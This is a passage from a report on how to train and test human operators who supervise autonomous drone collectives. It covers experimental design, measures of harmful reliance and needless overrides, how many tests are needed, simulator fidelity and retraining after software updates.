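| Power to change the outcome | Teach which command works in each state | A command that reaches the vehicles in time, and permission to use it |
| Access to the relevant information | Teach where to look and how to interpret it | Reports that are accurate and recent enough |
| Self-control | Practise decisions under stress and time pressure | A workload that leaves time to think |
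| Fitting intentions | Explain the mission's purpose and when to challenge the system | Managers who do not punish reasonable interventions |

Before blaming anyone, investigators could use these conditions to ask whether a well-trained person with the same display, time and authority could reasonably have prevented the harm. In the Tornado case, such a person may well have been unable to, because the crew had less than 10 seconds and their system had misclassified the aircraft. A testbed operator who issued *decide* without looking at a better target on the screen would be easier to hold responsible.

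Longo proposes assigning responsibility according to each person's actual ability and authority. Engineers would answer for how the interface shows uncertainty, operators for monitoring and intervention, commanders for the mission's objectives and limits, and the organisation for training and the division of roles. He also recommends logging the reasons available to the operator at the time. Reviews could then distinguish someone who broke a rule from someone who was overloaded or who reasonably disagreed with the rule.

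These measures assume that a well-trained person could do the job. Hawley came to doubt this after 35 years of working on Patriot. He writes that people are very poor at staying vigilant for long periods, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. If operators still cannot catch serious failures after thorough training, the organisation should change the system or restrict its use, because more training would mainly add things they could later be blamed for forgetting.

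## How can a training programme be tested before deployment?

Developers can test a course by having operators supervise a collective that sometimes chooses wrongly and recording how they respond. None of the studies described so far tested a course this way, so the design below borrows from experiments on AI advice, pilot training and medical training. Developers can use those experiments to build the test, but not to predict its results for a collective.

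### Four groups of operators

The test should vary the training and the interface separately. Half the operators learn only the commands, and half also experience the collective's failures. Within each half, some people use a basic display and others use an improved one. In the testbed, these displays could be the map and the icons. Researchers should assign people to the four groups at random to avoid the problem in Roundtree and colleagues' comparison, which tried each display at a different university.

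Suppose the first three groups accept these shares of the collective's wrong decisions:

| | Basic display | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 60% | 40% |
| Commands and failure exposure | 35% | ? |

Failure exposure lowers acceptance by 25 percentage points with the basic display, and the improved display lowers it by 20 points without failure exposure. If the two effects add up, the fourth group, which receives both remedies, will accept 15%. If it accepts 30%, exposure lowers acceptance by only 10 points once operators have the better display, probably because both remedies prevent the same errors. If it accepts 5%, each remedy makes the other more effective, perhaps because the display shows signs that only trained operators recognise. A developer who tested only the fourth group against the first could not tell which remedy had worked.

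The effects of training and on-screen guidance were not additive in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), a study of conventional AI advice. In one task, people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. Some first took lessons on when to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it. Some saw the same guidance on screen during the test.

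| Accuracy | Neither | Lessons | On-screen guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 77.2% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 79.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% | 74.4% | 69.8% | 73.7% |

If the effects of the two remedies had added up on the traffic-light task, people given both would have scored 86.8%. They scored lower, but chance may explain some of the shortfall, because only the gain from lessons alone was statistically significant. Neither remedy helped on the second task. A developer should therefore test the combination that operators will use, on the task they will do.

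Tests should also check whether an "improved" display actually helps operators. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples seemed to make an AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong recommendations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when people had to solve hard mazes.

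Running the collective without an operator is also useful, because it shows whether supervision helps at all. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) presents HARIS, an online search-and-rescue simulator built to compare a swarm supervised by untrained people with a fully autonomous one. Adding trained operators to that comparison would test the training course as well.

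A test with four groups needs many participants. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which tested a tutorial and explanations for AI advice, needed 244 participants by its own calculation to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect. With equal groups, detecting an interaction, where two effects don't simply add up, takes about four times as many people as detecting an average training effect of the same size. A developer with 40 operators can still run the test, but should report the range of effects that the results allow and not treat "no significant difference" as "no difference".

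### Equal practice time

All four groups should practise for the same time, because people get better with a system just by using it. In *Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models* (2017), operators' estimates of the drones' battery life became more accurate from one trial to the next, though not significantly. If the failure-exposure group also had an extra hour in the simulator, nobody could tell whether the failures or the extra hour had helped.

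*Knowing About Knowing* shows one way to give groups equal practice. All participants answered the same four practice questions with AI advice, but only the trained groups received feedback and explanations. In a test with a collective, the commands-only group could supervise as many practice decisions as the other group and have a review of the same length, but see the collective choose well every time. Both groups should hear the same warning that the collective can fail, so that the only difference between them is whether they have experienced a failure.

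Two groups given sessions of the same length may still get different amounts of practice. Van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, gave two groups of ten private pilots the same two-hour course on autopilot failures. One group had to diagnose each failure, while the other learned the correct procedure beforehand. The first group spent 12% longer flying during the course. Researchers should therefore log each trainee's time at the controls and, if necessary, give the faster group more runs.

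Interpreting changes over time also requires the untrained groups. In *Knowing About Knowing*, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% after the tutorial among people who had underestimated their own performance. The tutorial may have shaken their confidence, but their scores would probably have fallen anyway, because they had been classed as underestimating themselves partly for scoring unusually well on the first six questions. The before-and-after comparison included only people who took the tutorial. Comparing them with similar people who did not would show how much of the fall the tutorial caused.

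### Failures that trainees have not seen

A test should include both familiar and new failures, because one that only repeats failures from the course could reward memory alone. In van Leeuwen's test, pilots flew six flights, four with a new failure and two with one they had practised. Those who had practised diagnosis tended to handle the new failures better, and those who had learned procedures the familiar ones. None of these differences was significant, but a test without new failures could not have shown the pattern.

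A course for the testbed might cover stalled decisions and the bias towards nearby sites, and the test might add two collectives converging on one site. That failure could be easier or harder to handle than the others, so instructors could leave a different failure out of each class's training. Each failure would then be familiar to some trainees and new to others.

Failures in the test should also come without warning. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment in which 18 pilots faced stalls, wind shear and engine failures, and responded more slowly and less correctly when the event surprised them. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* created surprise with events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain immediately. The first failure in a test should therefore follow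 a long run of good decisions.

The test, like the course, needs different kinds of error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people use a diagnostic aid that was always right for several trials and then gave either no advice or wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

### The delayed retest

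A test on the last day of a course measures what operators know before they have had time to forget it. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles and found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap, so these findings do not establish a fixed rate of forgetting.

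The rate of decay also depends on the skill. Emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline between four and six months after training, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Novices in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* kept about 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, although the plausible range ran from 25% to 92%. These are mostly manual skills, so the habit of checking a collective may fade at a different rate.

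The safest choice is to retest operators after the longest gap they will face between training and a real failure. If that gap is six months, a retest after one week provides little evidence of how well they will perform by then. Researchers who want results at several delays should use different operators for each, because every retest also gives people practice.

### What to record

All operators in the test should face the same decisions. This is harder to arrange with a collective than with a diagnostic aid, because an operator who intervenes early may prevent a wrong decision from forming. A simple count of the wrong decisions each operator stopped would leave out that success. One solution is to start each trial from a saved state of the simulation, just before support for a target reaches 30%. The experimenters know the targets' true values, so they can class the leading target as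 right or wrong before any operator sees it. They should set the rule for this in advance. For example, a choice could count as wrong if a visible target is worth at least 0.1 more.

Operators should also supervise some runs from start to finish. Starting tests from saved states makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the operator's earlier influence on the collective.

| Measure | What to record in the testbed |
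|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong decisions | The share of wrong choices that the operator confirms with *decide* or allows to proceed |
| Overriding of right decisions | The share of right choices that the operator abandons or diverts |
| Checking | Which targets the operator compares before the collective commits, and whether they can report what they saw |
| Time to detect a failure | The time from the first visible sign until the operator reports the problem |
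| Choice and timing of commands | Whether the command can correct the failure, and how far its timing is from the best moment |
| Team outcome | The value of the chosen site, the time taken and any vehicles lost |

Acceptance and overriding are the main measures of reliance, and the other measures help explain them. An operator who accepts a wrong choice without checking needs different help from one who notices the problem but issues the wrong command.

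Researchers should record when an operator detects a problem separately from when the operator first gives a command. They could do this by asking operators to press a "problem" button and name the problem. A fast response doesn't show that the operator understands what is wrong. In one of van Leeuwen's tests, a jammed motor stopped the autopilot from controlling the aircraft's roll. The pilots who had practised diagnosis first touched the relevant controls after a median of 12 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for the others. Yet six of the ten pilots in the faster group could not say afterwards what had failed or what the effect was, compared with three of the ten in the slower group. With a collective, a quick command from someone who doesn't understand the problem could make it worse.

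In most experiments on AI advice, people make their own choice before seeing the AI's and can then change it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. Researchers can then tell whether the advice misled someone or they would have made the same mistake alone. In some trials, the testbed could hide the blue that indicates support until the operator has picked a target. Choosing first may make people more independent than they would be on a mission, so the other trials should show the blue from the start.

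### Trust ratings and quiz scores

Questionnaires and quizzes cost less than simulator tests, but they do not record what an operator does when the collective is wrong. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, if trust falls after training, operators could be accepting harmful decisions less often, overriding the collective needlessly more often, or both.

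Knowledge can improve while performance declines. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, trainees who returned after two months scored higher on the written test than at their previous refresher (17.6 against 16.6) but lower on the practical test (14.8 against 16.3). In Van Leeuwen's study, pilots who had practised diagnosis scored slightly lower on a ten-question quiz than the other group (6.2 against 7.0) but tended to respond faster to new failures. Neither difference between the pilot groups was significant, so this is only weak evidence of a mismatch between knowledge and performance.

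Researchers often measure what is easiest to measure. In *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) separated trainees' reactions, their learning, their behaviour at work and the outcomes for the organisation. They found 234 results for learning but only 26 for organisational outcomes. A quiz is still useful for diagnosing what training operators need. If they can explain the bias towards nearby sites but accept the choices it produces in the simulator, they need practice rather than another lecture.

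### When fewer harmful acceptances mean more errors

A course can achieve its main aim and still make the team perform worse. Suppose an operator takes equivalent tests before and after training. In each test, the operator supervises 40 decisions by the collective, which gets 32 right and 8 wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 8 | 6 | 2 |
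| Right decisions overridden, out of 32 | 3 | 10 |
| Total errors | 9 | 12 |

Harmful reliance falls from 75% to 25% of the wrong decisions, but needless overrides rise from about 9% to 31% of the right decisions, and the total number of errors rises by a third. A test that measured only harmful reliance would show a large improvement and miss the increase in total errors.

Whether the training was worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of a missed failure and V the cost of a needless override. The training pays if

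6M + 3V > 2M + 10V,

which simplifies to 4M > 7V, or M > 1.75V. A missed failure therefore has to cost more than 1.75 times as much as a needless override. If a missed failure wastes ten minutes and an override wastes four, training cuts the loss from 72 minutes to 60. If a missed failure wastes only five minutes, training increases the loss from 42 minutes to 50. The developer and the organisation that will use the system should agree on these costs before the test, so that nobody can choose a ratio afterwards to suit the result.

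The threshold of 1.75 also assumes that a fifth of the collective's decisions are wrong. If failures are rarer in service, the operator has fewer chances to catch one and more chances to override a good decision. In the next table, the operator's error rates stay the same and only the collective's failure rate changes.

| Share of the collective's decisions that are wrong | How many times more a missed failure must cost |
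|---|---|
| 20% | 1.75 |
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 5% | 8.3 |
| 1% | 43 |

Failures are nearly always more frequent in courses and tests than on the job. Van Leeuwen's pilots faced five different failures in a two-hour course, while a survey he cites found that Dutch airline pilots experience about three automation surprises a year. Instructors cannot avoid this, because practice at a realistic failure rate would take years. But they can end the course with a long block in which the collective fails about as often as it will in service, and measure overrides during it. Operators may become less suspicious during that block, which would reduce needless overrides. They may also check less, so the block should end with a failure.

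### How many tests are enough?

Suppose operators face 30 wrong decisions and accept none of them. The true rate of harmful acceptance could still be almost one in ten. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a harmful acceptance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

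(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful acceptances is below 1% takes 299 tests without one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A plan designed to allow one harmful acceptance would need 473 tests.

These totals count only wrong decisions. If a fifth of the decisions are wrong, operators have to supervise about 1,495 decisions to encounter 299 wrong ones. At roughly one decision a minute in the testbed, that would take about 25 hours. If one decision in 20 is wrong, it would take about 100 hours.

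The developer cannot avoid this by testing one operator 299 times, because the results would not be independent. One careful person might catch every error, but that would be little evidence of how the next person to take the course would perform. For example, suppose one operator in ten always accepts the collective's choice and the other nine never accept a wrong one. The average rate of harmful acceptance is 10%. If the developer tests three operators 100 times each, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three are careful and the developer records 300 successes.

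Real operators differ less starkly, but each operator's results are still correlated. In van Leeuwen's experiment, pilots who kept more of the automation working in one test flight tended to do so in the others. The consistency he reports for this measure implies an average correlation of about 0.3 between flights. If harmful acceptance were equally consistent, 300 tests spread over 30 operators would provide only as much information as about 81 independent tests (300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Seeing no harmful acceptances would then rule out rates above about 3.6%, rather than 1%. Two of his other measures were less consistent, so developers have to estimate the correlation from their own data.

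Testing how operators respond to surprise is even more restricted, because each person can have only one first failure. It takes 299 newly trained operators to show that fewer than 1% would accept the first wrong decision they meet, and few organisations will have that many. A feasible test of training therefore cannot show a low enough error rate for failures that could kill someone, which is a strong reason to rely on engineered limits for those failures.

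### Acting on the results

The pattern of errors across the four groups should help the developer decide what to change. These responses are proposals, because no study described here has compared them.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Operators with failure exposure catch wrong decisions, but those with commands only do not | Keep the failure exercises |
| Operators override many right decisions | Retrain them with more runs in which leaving the collective alone is best |
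| Operators check the right information but misread it | Change the display |
| Operators in all four groups miss the same failure, or notice it too late to correct it | Change the algorithm |
| Operators do well at first but poorly in the delayed retest | Schedule further training before the point where performance fell |
| Serious errors remain after these changes | Restrict use, for example to fewer collectives per operator or areas without people |

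If trained operators still take 40 seconds to find a conflict that they have only 30 seconds to act on, a warning or a locked target would probably close the gap more reliably than another course. Retraining is tempting even in such cases because it is usually the quickest response.

When retraining is the right response, it should match how much operators have retained. Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, distinguish initial, maintenance, booster and refresher training, partly by the learner's current competence. An operator who is only slower after six months may need just a few short exercises, while one who has gone back to accepting wrong decisions may have to repeat much of the course.

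The developer should then test the revised course or system with new operators and new failures, since people who repeat a test may do better because they remember it.

### Simulators that leave out the real failures

All these results depend on a simulator that reproduces the real system's failures. In pilot training, engineers can often add missing behaviour to the simulator once they know what it is. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested stall recovery in a simulator with a model of how the aircraft flies after it stalls. Van Leeuwen had to add sensor and system failures to his aircraft model.

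A collective's failures are harder to add to a simulator because they arise from interactions. A programmer could script a simulated collective to choose a poor site after three minutes. Trainees would learn what the failure looks like, but their commands would not affect it as they would in a real collective, so they might wrongly conclude that a second *investigate* command is harmless. A simulator can also leave out problems that real vehicles have. If its vehicles never lose their hub, trainees will never see support for a site linger after an *abandon* command.

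Before using a simulator for training, developers should compare it with recordings of physical vehicles. The comparison should cover group behaviour, such as how long the collective takes to reach a quorum and how often vehicles lose contact, and what happens after each command, because a simulator may reproduce an undisturbed collective well but respond wrongly to an operator. If the physical collective is too small or too expensive for a full test, a few sessions with it could still reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. Passing a test in the simulator should then qualify operators only for conditions in which the simulator and the physical vehicles behave alike.

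### Retraining after an update

An update to the collective's decision model can make a successful course harmful, for example if operators have learned to distrust support for nearby sites and the new model favours distant ones. Even a small change to the rules each vehicle follows can matter, because hundreds of vehicles apply it and respond to each other.

Developers can look for changes in the collective's behaviour before operators see the new version. They would run the old and new versions many times from the same fixed set of starting conditions, without an operator, and compare how often each chooses wrongly and in which conditions. They would then repeat the runs with a standard series of commands, since some failures appear only when someone intervenes. Any new kind of failure should be added to the hazard analysis and the course.

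If the behaviour has changed, a sample of trained operators should take the test again on the new version. The test should include decisions where applying the old lesson would now be wrong, to show whether operators have unlearned it. Telling them about the change may not be enough, for the same reason a warning about failures was not enough in the Berlin experiments.

The organisation also needs a rule for the period before retraining is complete. It could keep the old version in service, or allow only retrained operators to use the new one. If the update must be installed at once to fix a dangerous fault, the organisation could restrict the collective to simpler missions. The display should show which version is running, especially if operators move between collectives that receive updates at different times.
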